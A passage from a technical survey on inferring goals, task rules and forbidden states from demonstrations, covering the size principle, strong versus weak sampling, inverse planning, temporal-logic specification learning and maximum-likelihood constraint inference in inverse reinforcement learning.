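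Tenenbaum's full model, with two adjustable parameters, matched the ratings with an R² of 0.91. A version that ignored the size of the hypotheses reached 0.74, and one that always used the narrowest consistent rule on its list reached only 0.47. So these players favoured narrow rules, but much less strongly than the subset principle requires. With eight players, the study can show that the pattern exists but provides little evidence of how common it is.

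The model's list of hypotheses did not include the narrowest one, "exactly 60, 80, 10 and 30". That rule has 39 times the likelihood of "multiples of ten", but it would be a strange conclusion. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that if a learner gave every possible set of objects the same prior, the best hypothesis would always be the set containing only the examples. Averaging over all the sets would not help much, because each of the other 96 numbers would have the same probability, about 48 per cent, and the learner would have no reason to prefer 50 to 51. To generalise, a learner needs a prior that concentrates on a small number of natural hypotheses. The size principle then favours the narrowest of those. So whether a learner should infer "this exact spot" from three cups placed in one spot depends on whether an exact spot is a natural thing to want.

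### One Dalmatian and three Dalmatians

Xu and Tenenbaum taught 22 students at MIT and Stanford invented words such as "fep" by showing them photographs of examples. For a given word, the students saw one Dalmatian, three Dalmatians, three different dogs or three different animals. They then picked out the other feps from 24 photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. Other trials followed the same pattern with green peppers and yellow trucks, and the results are averages over all three kinds of object.

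After seeing one Dalmatian called a "fep", the students extended the word to 96 per cent of the other Dalmatians, 76 per cent of the other dogs and 9 per cent of the other animals. After three Dalmatians, the figures were 95, 16 and 1 per cent. The two extra Dalmatians were consistent with the meaning "dog", so a learner who only eliminates inconsistent meanings would have had no reason to narrow the word's meaning. Xu and Tenenbaum explain the change as a response to a suspicious coincidence. If "fep" meant "dog" and the examples were a random sample of dogs, three Dalmatians would be a surprising result.

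More examples made the students more cautious only when the examples were similar. After seeing three different dogs, they extended the word to 91 per cent of the other dogs, compared with 76 per cent after one Dalmatian. After seeing three different animals, they extended it to 87 per cent of the other animals. Demonstrations of a task should work the same way, with cups in three different shelf spots favouring the broad goal, just as three cups in one spot favour the narrow one.

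The figures also give a rough idea of how strongly people respond to each extra example. The odds of extending the word to another dog fell by a factor of 17, from about 3.2:1 after one Dalmatian to 0.19:1 after three. If these choices reflect the students' degrees of belief, each additional Dalmatian cut the odds of the broader meaning by a factor of about 4. That is close to the factor of 5 per cup in the kitchen example. But random sampling would justify a factor equal to the ratio of dogs to Dalmatians, which is far more than 4. Either people measure a category's size by something other than the number of its members, or they respond less strongly than they should under random sampling.

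The students' prior beliefs also mattered. The size principle alone favours "Dalmatian" over "dog" even after one example, but most students chose "dog". According to a passage reproduced in lecture slides by the Centre for Language Evolution (2021), the word-learning model matched adults' choices only when it included an extra preference for everyday categories such as "dog", on top of a general preference for distinctive categories. In some ways, preschool children's choices were closer to those of the model without that extra preference.

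Some of the narrowing could come from how the students saw the examples. They all did the single-example trials first, so a student who had already taken one word to mean "dog" might have treated three Dalmatians as a hint that another word meant something else. The three photographs also appeared together, which made their similarity hard to miss. In a version with toys for 36 three- and four-year-olds, Xu and Tenenbaum gave each child either single examples or sets of three, and the experimenter picked out the three toys one at a time. This avoided the fixed order, but the rest of the toys lay in front of the child. If someone looking for examples of a word keeps passing over the Labrador, a child can reasonably conclude that the word doesn't mean "dog". The child would then be reasoning about what the speaker intends, without needing to assume that the examples were random.

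Psychologists have not settled how general the effect is. Peterson (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, calls the case for treating the size principle as a law "far from conclusive". Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, note that the leading models of generalisation and categorisation differ qualitatively, although the two problems are closely related. Many categorisation models compare a new object with each stored example and add up the similarities. In these models, adding another Dalmatian as an example of a fep makes a Labrador more acceptable as one, whereas under the size principle it makes the Labrador less acceptable.

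### Strong and weak sampling

The size principle applies under strong sampling but not under weak sampling. Suppose a doctor tests whoever walks into the clinic and finds a healthy patient with a hormone level of 60. This is a weak sample of healthy levels. If she instead tested someone chosen at random from a group of healthy people, the sample would be strong. Finding more healthy people with similar levels would favour a narrow healthy range over a broad one only in the second case.

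Tenenbaum traces the weak-sampling approach to the psychologist Roger Shepard, whose 1987 theory dealt with generalisation from a single example. The weak-sampling version of Tenenbaum's model, which ignores size, matched the players' ratings after one number but could not reproduce the way their answers sharpened after four. The same happened in a word-learning task with one or three examples. The weak-sampling model reached an R² of 0.83, but only because it accounted for the trials with one example, while the full model reached 0.98.

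This is good evidence that people can use strong sampling, but the experiments also encouraged them to do so. The number-game instructions described the examples as chosen at random from the numbers the program accepts, and the word learners saw examples that a speaker had deliberately labelled. Someone who watches a neighbour tidy her kitchen has no such information about why the cup went where it did. The results are also averages, so when students extend a word to 16 per cent of the other dogs, most of them may have narrowed its meaning while a few ignored the coincidence completely, or all of them may have been slightly unsure.

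A learner can also assume something between the two. In the kitchen with ten places, suppose that with probability θ the person chose the place herself, and otherwise a visitor picked one of the ten at random and she approved it. If she makes no mistakes, a cup in the leftmost spot has the probability

θ × 1 + (1 − θ) × 1/10

under the narrow goal, and

θ × 1/5 + (1 − θ) × 1/10

under the broad one. With θ = 1 the Bayes factor for the narrow goal is 5 per cup and 125 after three, as before. With θ = 0.5 it is 3.7 per cup and 49 after three, and with θ = 0.1 it is 1.7 per cup and about 5 after three. Two observers could watch the same three placements, reason correctly and still differ greatly in their confidence, only because they made different assumptions about how the examples came about.

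### Inferring where someone is going

When people watch someone act, they see a route rather than a labelled example, and some routes take more effort than others. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, tested whether people infer goals from routes as a Bayesian observer of a Boltzmann-rational agent would. Participants watched a dot, described as an intelligent alien, move through a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. The grid contained three possible goals, marked A, B and C, and a wall that sometimes had a gap. The models assign a penalty of 1 to each straight step and √2 to each diagonal step until the alien reaches its goal.

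One model assumed a single fixed goal, another allowed the goal to change along the way, and another allowed the alien to visit a subgoal first. Baker and colleagues also tried a simple heuristic, which assumes the alien is heading for whatever it moved towards in its latest move. In the first experiment, 16 people rated the three goals each time the animation paused. In the second, another 16 saw a longer route and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched up to four complete routes and predicted which way the same alien would go from a new starting point. The table gives each model's correlation with people's judgements, corrected for overfitting.

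| Model | Judging during the route | Judging afterwards | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The heuristic did nearly as well as the best model in the first experiment because most routes clearly indicated one goal. It failed on routes where the latest moves were ambiguous but earlier ones were not. For example, when the wall had a gap and the alien went around the wall anyway, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, since an alien heading for B would have used the gap. When the wall was solid, participants did not treat the same detour as evidence against B. They were considering what else the alien could have done, which the Boltzmann formula represents as the choice set.

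The best-fitting β depended on which goals a model allowed. In the first experiment it was 0.5 for the fixed-goal model, 2 for the model with changing goals and 2.5 for the one with subgoals. For a choice between two options whose values differ by 1, β = 0.5 means choosing the better one 62 per cent of the time, and β = 2 means choosing it 88 per cent of the time. The fixed-goal model could explain detours only as mistakes, so fitting the same judgements required a lower β, which means a more error-prone alien. A high estimate of how often somebody makes mistakes can therefore be a sign that the model allows too few goals. The best β also varied with the task. In the second experiment it fell to 0.5 for the changing-goal model, perhaps partly because participants were now told that scientists were unsure how the aliens decide where to go.

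The third experiment comes closest to the choice between a narrow and a broad goal. "Reach the triangle by way of this square" is narrower than "reach the triangle", because fewer routes satisfy it. Baker and colleagues point out that an observer who adds enough subgoals can explain any route perfectly. Their model limits this by giving goals with a subgoal a prior probability (0.6 in the best fit) and spreading it over every square that could be the subgoal. The spreading has the same effect as dividing the prior among the five one-spot goals on the shelf.

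Participants inferred a subgoal when the alien made a detour that nothing in the maze explained, and they became more confident when routes from different starting points passed through the same square. They did not infer one when the routes shared a square only because a wall forced the alien through it, so repetition alone did not lead them to adopt the narrower goal. If people reason the same way about someone putting away cups in a kitchen, they should be less ready to infer that the cups belong in a particular spot when three go in the nearest one than when three go in one that is awkward to reach.

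Both successful goal models failed in at least one experiment. The one that allowed goals to change matched people best in the first two experiments but not in the third. Baker and colleagues show that some model of this type can match people closely in each task, but they do not explain how people know which kinds of goal to consider.

### Goals that nobody has listed in advance

In the first two maze experiments, the possible goals were marked on the screen. People watching everyday behaviour have to come up with possible goals, and they cannot assign any probability to a goal they never think of. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues studied this in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), using a game in which someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. They told 100 participants only that it was an English word of three to eight letters, which left between 145 and 807 possible words,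 depending on the available blocks. Participants typed as many guesses as they liked and could revise them as the stacking continued.

In the proposed explanation, the observer first thinks of words that would complete the letters already stacked, then drops those that make the builder's moves look irrational. If the builder puts an "i" on top of "nk", "pink" comes to mind. If the builder then puts a "t" on top of the "p", "pink" becomes unlikely, because the builder would have to take the "t" off to spell it. For the second step, the model assumes the builder is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1.

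Zhi-Xuan and colleagues scored the overlap between the model's guesses and the participants' from 0 to 1. The best version kept only two candidate words at a time and scored 0.35. Exact Bayesian inference over every possible word scored 0.31, and completing the letters without checking the moves scored between 0.30 and 0.32. Two random halves of the participants scored 0.44 against each other, so the model missed much of what people had in common. The differences are small, and the researchers excluded 175 of 800 responses because they came from people who never updated their guesses or never removed any. But participants discarded words that no sensible builder could have been aiming for, which word completion alone can't easily explain.

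People also made mistakes that an exact Bayesian observer would avoid. In one scenario the first few moves suggested "atom" or "custom", and participants kept giving those words a high weight after later moves had stopped supporting them. Someone who considers only a couple of goals at a time can infer too narrow a goal because the broader one did not occur to her. The order of the evidence then matters, which it did not in the cup example.

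Another way to handle an open-ended set of goals is to write each goal as a small program that scores what happens. In *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues had people invent goals for a computer game in which the player launches a ball at an angle. One participant's goal gave 10 points for landing the ball in the top bin, 5 for getting it over the conveyor belts without touching a portal, and −5 for hitting the portal. After exclusions, there were 394 goals, and each player attempted her own at least six times. An algorithm then had to work out which goal a set of attempts belonged to.

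The game has 100 levels of power and 360 angles, so the algorithm could score all 36,000 possible shots under every goal. It shared some of each shot's score with neighbouring shots, to give credit for near misses, and then used a Boltzmann rule to turn the scores into probabilities. It multiplied the probabilities of the recorded shots under each goal and chose the goal with the highest product. In tests with between two and eight candidate goals, it always did substantially better than chance. But each shot carried little information. On goals that Davidson and colleagues had held back when tuning the algorithm, the typical recorded shot was only about 2.4 times as probable under the player's real goal as under random firing. The algorithm treats each shot as an attempt to get the best score, but they suggest that some players may have aimed imprecisely or deliberately shown a range of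 outcomes.

The algorithm has no prior over goals, which does little harm when all the candidates are goals that people invented for the same level. But if it could write its own programs, it could write one that gives points only for the six recorded shots, and no other program would make those shots more probable. Such a program would be like the rule "exactly 60, 80, 10 and 30". Davidson and colleagues therefore propose learning a prior from their collection of human goals before attempting the open-ended problem.

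The word builders and ball players had real goals that an observer could get right or wrong. But in the word-learning experiments the only standard was how the students chose to use the new word, and Baker and colleagues scored their models by agreement with the participants' ratings. A close match means that the model captures how the participants reason, but they may all be making the same mistake. Xu and Tenenbaum say that the rationality of the size principle depends on how widely the assumption of random examples holds. A neighbour who sees three cups go to an awkward corner of the shelf may conclude, as these models predict, that they belong there, but he is wrong if the owner only puts them there out of habit.

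## Learning task rules and forbidden places from demonstrations

Many tasks have conditions that a reward for the final result doesn't capture. A person laying a table may want to put the large plate down before the small one and always keep their sleeves away from the candle. Two families of methods infer such conditions from demonstrations. One searches for a logical formula that describes correct ways to do the task. The other starts from a known reward, such as reaching the shelf quickly, and infers which places or actions the demonstrator had to avoid. In both, a condition that excludes more behaviour makes the remaining behaviour more probable, as in the size principle. Unless the number of conditions a robot can add is limited, the best explanation of three demonstrations is that all other behaviour was forbidden.

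### Rules for setting a dinner table

In 2018, Shah, Kamath and colleagues presented a logic-based method in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* and tested it on recordings of people setting a dinner table. They wrote the rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Each candidate formula is a set of clauses that must all hold. An "always" clause might require the person's wrists to stay clear of the centrepiece. An "eventually" clause requires a piece such as the bowl to end up in its place if the meal calls for it. An "order" clause requires one piece to be in place before another. With one centrepiece and eight pieces of tableware, a formula can have up to 37 clauses: one "always" clause, eight "eventually" clauses and 28 "order" clauses, one for each pair of pieces.

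The prior gives each "always" and "eventually" clause a probability of 0.8. Shah and colleagues tried three priors for the orders. A single-sequence prior puts all the pieces in one fixed order, so it can't represent a task in which the order doesn't matter. A chains prior shuffles the pieces and cuts the sequence into chains, with a 0.3 chance of a cut after each piece. Order matters only within a chain. A trees prior lets the sequence branch, so a piece must come before everything further along its branches, but pieces on different branches can go down in any order. All three favour tasks that require some order. Even under the chains prior, the probability that none of the eight pieces has to precede another is 0.3⁷, or 0.02 per cent.

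Shah and colleagues had no model of how people lay tables, so they used a substitute for the likelihood that depends only on the number of clauses. A formula with N clauses has 2ᴺ possible combinations of kept and broken clauses, and only one of them keeps every clause. If all the combinations are equally likely by chance, then for two formulas that a demonstration satisfies,

P(D | formula 1) / P(D | formula 2) = 2^(N₁ − N₂)

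Each extra clause therefore doubles the likelihood of each demonstration that satisfies it. Three such demonstrations multiply the combined likelihood by 8, and ten multiply it by about 1,000. Shah and colleagues name Tenenbaum's size principle as the inspiration.

Counting clauses exaggerates how much a fixed sequence excludes. Three pieces can be placed in six orders, so requiring one particular order should gain a factor of 6 per demonstration. But the formula contains three order clauses, because "A before C" counts separately even though it follows from "A before B" and "B before C", and three clauses give a factor of 8. For a fixed sequence of all eight pieces, the correct factor is 40,320, while counting clauses gives about 268 million.

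A prior that penalises each clause would only delay this. If a clause has a prior probability of 0.1, four demonstrations that satisfy it are enough to make it more probable than not, and if the prior is 0.01, seven are enough. The prior of 0.8 has the opposite effect, since it gives "always" and "eventually" clauses odds of 4:1 in favour before any demonstrations.

The fuller account, *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019), describes 71 demonstrations by six people. The true rules had 12 clauses: keep the wrists away from the centrepiece, place each of the eight pieces if the meal calls for it, and put down the large plate, the small plate and the bowl in that order. With the chains prior, the true formula was among the five most probable however many demonstrations the method used. With the trees prior, the method added ordering rules that were not part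 of the task. After all 71 demonstrations, its most probable formula still required placing the fork before the spoon.

Shah and colleagues measure similarity as the number of clauses that the inferred and true formulas share, divided by the number that appear in either. They report similarities above 90 per cent. But a formula with all 12 true clauses and the false rule about the fork scores 12/13, or 92 per cent, so an inferred goal can score this high and still be slightly too narrow.

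The demonstrators had broken the false rule in four of the 71 recordings. The method can still infer it because Shah and colleagues set the penalty for a violation to cancel about four satisfying demonstrations. The four violations therefore cancel 16 of the 67 demonstrations in which the rule held, and the other 51 each double its likelihood. With this penalty, any order that people follow more than 80 per cent of the time eventually becomes a rule. Much the same happens with the habitual cup placements, where a robot that allows for slips dismisses the exceptions. Some of the 67 demonstrations may not reflect a habit, because a demonstration also satisfies the rule if the meal needed no fork or no spoon.

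Shah and colleagues argue that extra ordering rules constrain the task too much but do not lead to incorrect behaviour. That is true if the robot lays the table itself and has every piece available. But a robot checking someone else's work would reject a table laid correctly in a different order, and a robot that has learned to place the fork before the spoon will leave the spoon in the drawer if the fork is in the dishwasher.

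In a simulated task with five places to visit in any order, both the chains prior and the trees prior led to the correct formula after ten or more demonstrations. With fewer, chance patterns in the order of visits could be mistaken for a rule. If the traveller picks an order at random and can reach all five places, an average of 2.5 of the ten pairs of places will be visited in the same order in all of the first three demonstrations. After ten demonstrations, the average is 0.02.

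The method can also miss real rules. In another simulation, an agent visited four places in a fixed order, and with the trees prior the method did not recover every required order even from 30 demonstrations. The likelihood is probably not the cause, since including an order that all 30 demonstrations satisfy multiplies it by about a billion. The method searches for formulas by random sampling, and 10,000 samples may have been too few to find the right one. When Shah and colleagues instead gave every satisfied formula the same likelihood, as under weak sampling, the method tended to choose simple formulas that left out much of the task. The preference for more clauses therefore helped here, because the true task had many rules.

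The clause count assumes that every clause has an even chance of being satisfied by accident. This is about right for the order of two pieces, but not for something that would nearly always happen anyway. Shah and colleagues also applied the method to 24 simulated air-combat exercises that an expert had labelled as successes or failures. For the objective "lose no more than 25 per cent of friendly aircraft", the inferred formula also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons, only because they usually did so in the successful missions.

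### Comparing the demonstrator with random actions

A likelihood that measures how often a rule would hold by chance avoids this problem. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, define a rule as the set of all action sequences that satisfy it. Let q be the probability that random actions satisfy the rule, and let p be the share of the demonstrations that do. If k of n demonstrations satisfy the rule, their likelihood compared with random behaviour is

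(p/q)ᵏ × ((1 − p)/(1 − q))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If the demonstrator always keeps a rule, the rule gains a factor of 1/q each time, where q is the probability that random actions satisfy it. The factor is 2 when random actions satisfy the rule half the time, the same as for one of Shah's clauses, but only 1.05 when they satisfy it 95 per cent of the time, so a rule that is easy to satisfy by accident gains little. The method discards any rule that the demonstrator keeps less often than random actions would.

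Occasional failures lower a rule's score without ruling it out. Suppose a kitchen has ten places to put a cup, five of them on a shelf, and a demonstrator puts four cups in the leftmost shelf spot and a fifth elsewhere on the shelf. Random placement would hit the leftmost spot with probability 0.1 and the shelf with probability 0.5. Under the leftmost-spot rule, with its observed success rate of 0.8, these placements are (0.8/0.1)⁴ × (0.2/0.9), or about 910, times as likely as under random placement. Under the shelf rule, which she followed every time, they are only 2⁵, or 32, times as likely. The narrow rule is therefore ahead by about 28 to 1, despite the one failure.

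This happens because the method fits a separate error rate to each rule. For the narrow rule, that rate is one in five, which accounts for the fifth cup as a miss of the leftmost spot. In the long run, the method chooses the narrow rule whenever more than about 58 per cent of her cups go in the leftmost spot, even if she always uses the shelf. This threshold is within the 53 to 69 per cent range found earlier for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, so the bias does not depend on the exact noise model.

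Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that when rules are nested and the same demonstrations satisfy all of them, the narrowest rule always scores highest. Only the list of candidates then keeps the method from inferring a rule that permits nothing but the demonstrations themselves. In their experiment, a short grammar generated 930 rules about the colours of tiles in a grid. The robot started with rules to recharge on a yellow tile and avoid red tiles, which stood for lava. From five demonstrations, the method correctly inferred the missing rule, which was to dry off on a brown tile after stepping in water and before recharging. A rule to follow exactly one of the five demonstrated routes would have scored higher, but the grammar could not express it.

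The same grid shows why someone might prefer a strict rule to a reward. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues removed the water and drying tiles and used maximum-entropy IRL to learn a reward for recharging and avoiding lava. The best route under this reward avoided the lava, but when they removed one of the charging tiles, the best route under the same reward went straight through the lava. The discount factor was 0.69, so each extra step made a later reward worth 31 per cent less, and a long detour could reduce the total reward by more than the lava penalty. The demonstrations showed that the person avoided lava on the original map, but not how large the penalty had to be on other maps. The rule "never touch lava" excludes more behaviour than the learned reward, and in this case it was the correct interpretation.

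Another way to limit narrowing is to look for the shortest formula. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, do this for recordings that a faulty sensor may have corrupted. For each recording, the formula must fit at least one version with at most k entries changed. They also allow the formula to misclassify a set share of the demonstrations. In their tests, this recovered formulas closer to the true ones than earlier methods did.

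A short formula can still be narrow, though. "Always a" is as short as "eventually a" but excludes far more behaviour. Fahim and colleagues also use examples of what not to do, which a person tidying her kitchen doesn't normally provide. Without such examples, the shortest formula that fits may contain almost no information about the task.

### Adding prohibitions to a known reward

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the robot already knows the reward, and they explain a person's detours by inferring which states, actions or features of the environment are off limits. They use the trajectory model from Ziebart and colleagues, in which the probability of a trajectory with total reward R is exp(R) divided by the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories. Their only change is to give probability 0 to any trajectory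 that breaks a prohibition, so the sum covers only the allowed trajectories.

Suppose the robot adds a prohibition that none of the N demonstrations breaks. The reward of each demonstrated trajectory stays the same, so the numerator does not change. The denominator loses the terms for the trajectories that are now forbidden. Every term is positive, so the denominator can only shrink or stay the same. If the forbidden trajectories previously had a total probability m, the denominator falls to 1 − m times its old value, and the likelihood of the demonstrations rises by a factor of

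(1/(1 − m))ᴺ

This factor is never below 1, so no prohibition that fits the demonstrations can lower their likelihood.

For example, suppose the person can take only four routes from the door to the shelf, all equally short. She takes route 1 twice and route 2 once.

| Prohibitions | Routes left | Likelihood of the three walks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1/64 |
| A tile on route 4 | 3 | 1/27 |
| Tiles on routes 3 and 4 | 2 | 1/8 |

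Forbidding more of the routes the demonstrator did not take keeps raising the likelihood of her demonstrations until only the routes she took are left. Scobee and Sastry note that if any combination of states and actions can be forbidden, the best answer is always to forbid everything the demonstrations do not contain. Their uniform prior over prohibitions does not prevent this.

To avoid that outcome, Scobee and Sastry add prohibitions one at a time. Their algorithm considers each state, action or feature that appears in no demonstration, and forbids the one that would appear in the largest share of the expected trajectories. It then recalculates the expected trajectories and repeats the process. They prove that this greedy procedure removes at least 63 per cent as much probability as the best set of the same number of prohibitions would. The guarantee concerns how well the prohibitions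 explain the demonstrations, and it would hold even if every prohibition were false.

### When to stop adding prohibitions

The algorithm stops when another prohibition would bring the predicted routes only slightly closer to the recorded ones. Scobee and Sastry measure the gap by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. In this model, adding a prohibition that removes a share m of the expected trajectories reduces the divergence by −ln(1 − m). They set the threshold at 0.1, so the algorithm adds a prohibition only if m exceeds about 9.5 per cent.

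Scobee and Sastry chose that threshold because it does not depend on the number of demonstrations, whereas the probability of a whole set of demonstrations changes with the size of the set. But an unused tile is much weaker evidence that the tile is forbidden after three walks than after a hundred. If people who are free to step on a tile do so on 9.5 per cent of their walks, three walks will all miss it 74 per cent of the time.

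Bayes' rule can take this into account. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) applies it to the probability that an inferred prohibition is real. If the prior probability is c, this works out as

c / (c + (1 − c)(1 − m)ᴺ)

The last column of the table shows how popular an unused tile must be before a prohibition on it becomes more likely than not, given a prior of 1 per cent.

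| Number of walks | Chance that all of them miss a tile that 9.5% of free walks would cross | Share of free walks that must cross a tile to make a prohibition probable |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 78% |
| 10 | 37% | 37% |
| 100 | 0.005% | 4.5% |

This prior is much stricter than the fixed threshold with three walks, and more lenient with a hundred. The calculation in *Discretizing Dynamics* still makes the generous assumption that if any tile is forbidden, it is the one the algorithm picked. But the algorithm picks the tile after seeing the data, so the prior has to be divided among the candidate tiles, as it was among the one-spot goals.

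Scobee and Sastry found the same dependence on the amount of data when they simulated a traveller crossing a grid of 81 cells. The share of inferred prohibitions that were false fell as the number of demonstrations increased and rose when they lowered the threshold. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predicted routes matched the recorded ones closely even though a large share of the prohibitions were false, so a close match to a few demonstrations does not show that the prohibitions are correct.

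The algorithm also missed a real prohibition. The traveller was not allowed to move diagonally up and to the left, but she had no reason to make that move on the way to her goal, so its absence from her demonstrations was unsurprising. Demonstrations reveal a forbidden place only if the demonstrator would otherwise have had a reason to go there. A robot with a different goal could therefore enter a forbidden place that the first traveller never came near.

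Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into one-foot squares and learned a reward for ordinary walking from recordings made without the obstacle. The algorithm found the obstacle in the middle of the room. It missed some of the squares the obstacle covered, but forbidding the ones it found already made routes through the others unlikely. Although the volunteers had a real reason for their detour, the algorithm also mistook three squares of empty floor beside their paths for part of the obstacle.

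This method's exponential model allows for demonstrators taking a slightly longer route than necessary, but it gives a probability of 0 to any route that breaks a prohibition. If a demonstrator carelessly steps onto a forbidden tile even once, the method rules out that prohibition, however many other walks avoided the tile, and the inferred task becomes too broad. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method needs demonstrations without violations.

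One alternative is to infer penalties instead of absolute prohibitions. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) compares such a method with Scobee and Sastry's and finds that it makes fewer errors when demonstrations are scarce, if the threshold for calling something a constraint is high enough. In further tests on simulated grids, *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) reports almost no false constraints even from small sets of demonstrations. But these tests count a constraint as false only when its estimated probability exceeds the true one by more than a chosen margin, so a small unnecessary penalty doesn't count as an error.

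### Prohibitions when actions can go wrong

If the floor is slippery, a person may end up on a forbidden tile without choosing to, so her route no longer shows exactly what she intended. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to such cases with a version of the maximum-entropy model in which each choice can depend only on what has already happened. It also replaces absolute prohibitions on states with risk limits, so the person may accept some probability of landing on a dangerous tile, up to a maximum that the robot has to infer.

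McPherson and colleagues prove that here too the likelihood is always highest at the lowest limit that doesn't exclude any demonstration. Apart from a lower bound that keeps nearby tiles usable, the inferred tolerance is the largest risk that the person happened to take. Someone who would accept a 25 per cent chance of landing on the tile, but never had a reason to take more than a 2 per cent chance, will look far more cautious than she is.

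The test of the method used 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid where each move had a 10 per cent chance of going in a random other direction. The risk limit was fixed in advance, so the test didn't show how well the method infers a person's tolerance for risk. The method recovered true prohibitions in its first five steps, but at the sixth it added a false one just beyond the edge of the area that the demonstrations covered. The gain in likelihood dropped sharply after the fourth step, so a rule that stopped at the drop would have missed the fifth true prohibition.

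### Recent work on few or imperfect demonstrations

Most methods that forbid unused behaviour forbid too much. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, describe the usual result as a constraint that forbids everything the expert did not do. One response is to treat only better alternatives as evidence of a constraint. If the person passed up a shortcut that would have earned a higher reward, something may have stopped her, whereas she had no particular reason to take an alternative that was no better. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) had already located unsafe areas from higher-reward routes that the demonstrator passed up.

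*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) is the latest version of this idea. The method uses safe demonstrations to learn how a robot moves, then simulates small changes to the demonstrated actions. It treats a change as a likely violation if it would have earned a higher reward, including an estimate of the reward still to come. Zhang, Chou and Chiu prove that if the demonstrator behaved optimally, every such change must break a constraint. In the example with four equally short routes, this test would forbid none of them, whereas maximum likelihood would forbid the two unused ones.

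The proof also shows that if the demonstrator isn't optimal and overlooks a shortcut, the robot may forbid it, because it looks like an improvement she deliberately rejected. The method therefore avoids one kind of unwarranted narrowing but is vulnerable to another, which is worse with less competent demonstrators.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a simpler case in which the robot knows the form of the constraint and has to infer a single number from one demonstration. For two simulated walking robots, the number was the position of a wall at −3, with only larger values permitted. The method searches for a position that would make the demonstration optimal. It placed the wall at −2.98 for HalfCheetah but at −2.05 for BlockedAnt, which forbids almost a full unit of free space. They report that the BlockedAnt demonstration fitted the conditions for optimality less well. The demonstrator apparently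 stopped short of the wall, and the method treated the stopping point as the wall. An earlier method, which also used recordings of suboptimal behaviour, gave −1.23 for HalfCheetah and −3.99 for BlockedAnt, so it forbade too much for the first and too little for the second.

When the shape of the forbidden area was unknown, Zhang and colleagues compared the inferred and true areas in four simulated mazes. The overlap (the area the two share divided by the total area they cover) averaged 0.71, against 0.43 for the earlier method. This shows that the new method is better at locating forbidden areas, but not whether it forbids too much, because the test always counted the 15 per cent of each maze rated most likely to be forbidden as forbidden. Violations during simulated driving fell in all four mazes. The tests on more complex robots used 50,000 recorded steps, so they provide little evidence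 about learning from a few demonstrations.

Even perfect demonstrations can suggest too large a forbidden area. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that constraint learning tends to recover both the states that count as failures and the states from which failure has become unavoidable. For example, a cyclist one metre from a wall at full speed hasn't hit it yet but can no longer stop, so a careful cyclist will never be in that position. Avoiding such states makes sense for the same cyclist, but how many there are depends on the brakes, so a robot with better brakes would inherit prohibitions it does not need.

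A person's equipment can have a similar effect. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) considers competent people controlling a robot through a limited interface. If a joystick moves an arm along only one axis at a time, every demonstration will be a series of right-angled turns, and a learner may conclude that diagonal movement is undesirable. The paper notes that IRL can infer rewards that reflect such limits. More demonstrations with the same joystick would make the false conclusion look more certain, since nobody using it could demonstrate a diagonal movement.

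Demonstrations from people with different aims can help show which places are forbidden. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, separate the constraints that several experts share from each expert's own preferences. One person may never use a tile just because it is out of her way, but if people on many different errands all walk around it, it is probably off limits. A robot can also ask for informative demonstrations, as in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025), where it chooses starting points and destinations that should reduce its uncertainty about the constraint. If the free squares beside the volunteers' obstacle had been on the shortest route to some destination, a few more walks would probably have shown that they were allowed.

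## A robot arm that learns to spill coffee

Some people cannot demonstrate what they want. In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) describe a person who uses a joystick to guide an assistive robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. She wants the cup to stay upright, but the arm has so many joints that the best she can do is keep the cup from turning over completely. She spills coffee in every demonstration, and the robot has to work out whether she meant to.

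The robot's inference depends on the choice set, the alternatives summed in the denominator of the Boltzmann likelihood. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), by Jeon, Milli and Dragan, points out that someone comparing two recorded movements has an explicit choice set of two. A demonstrator has no such list, so the robot must assume one, and IRL methods usually assume that she could have performed any possible trajectory. Under that assumption, this user could have kept the cup upright but tilted it every time, so the robot infers that she wanted to tilt it.

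### One demonstration and several choice sets

Suppose the robot considers two rewards with equal priors: the share of the coffee that stays in the cup and the share that spills. In Jonnavittula and Losey's example, the user's best demonstration spills 75 per cent. The table shows the calculation for β = 5, with possible trajectories that spill 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent.

| Spills in the assumed choice set | P(demonstration), keep the coffee | P(demonstration), spill it | Bayes factor |
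|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% | 0.017 | 0.205 | 12.2 for spilling |
| 75 and 100% | 0.777 | 0.223 | 3.5 for keeping |
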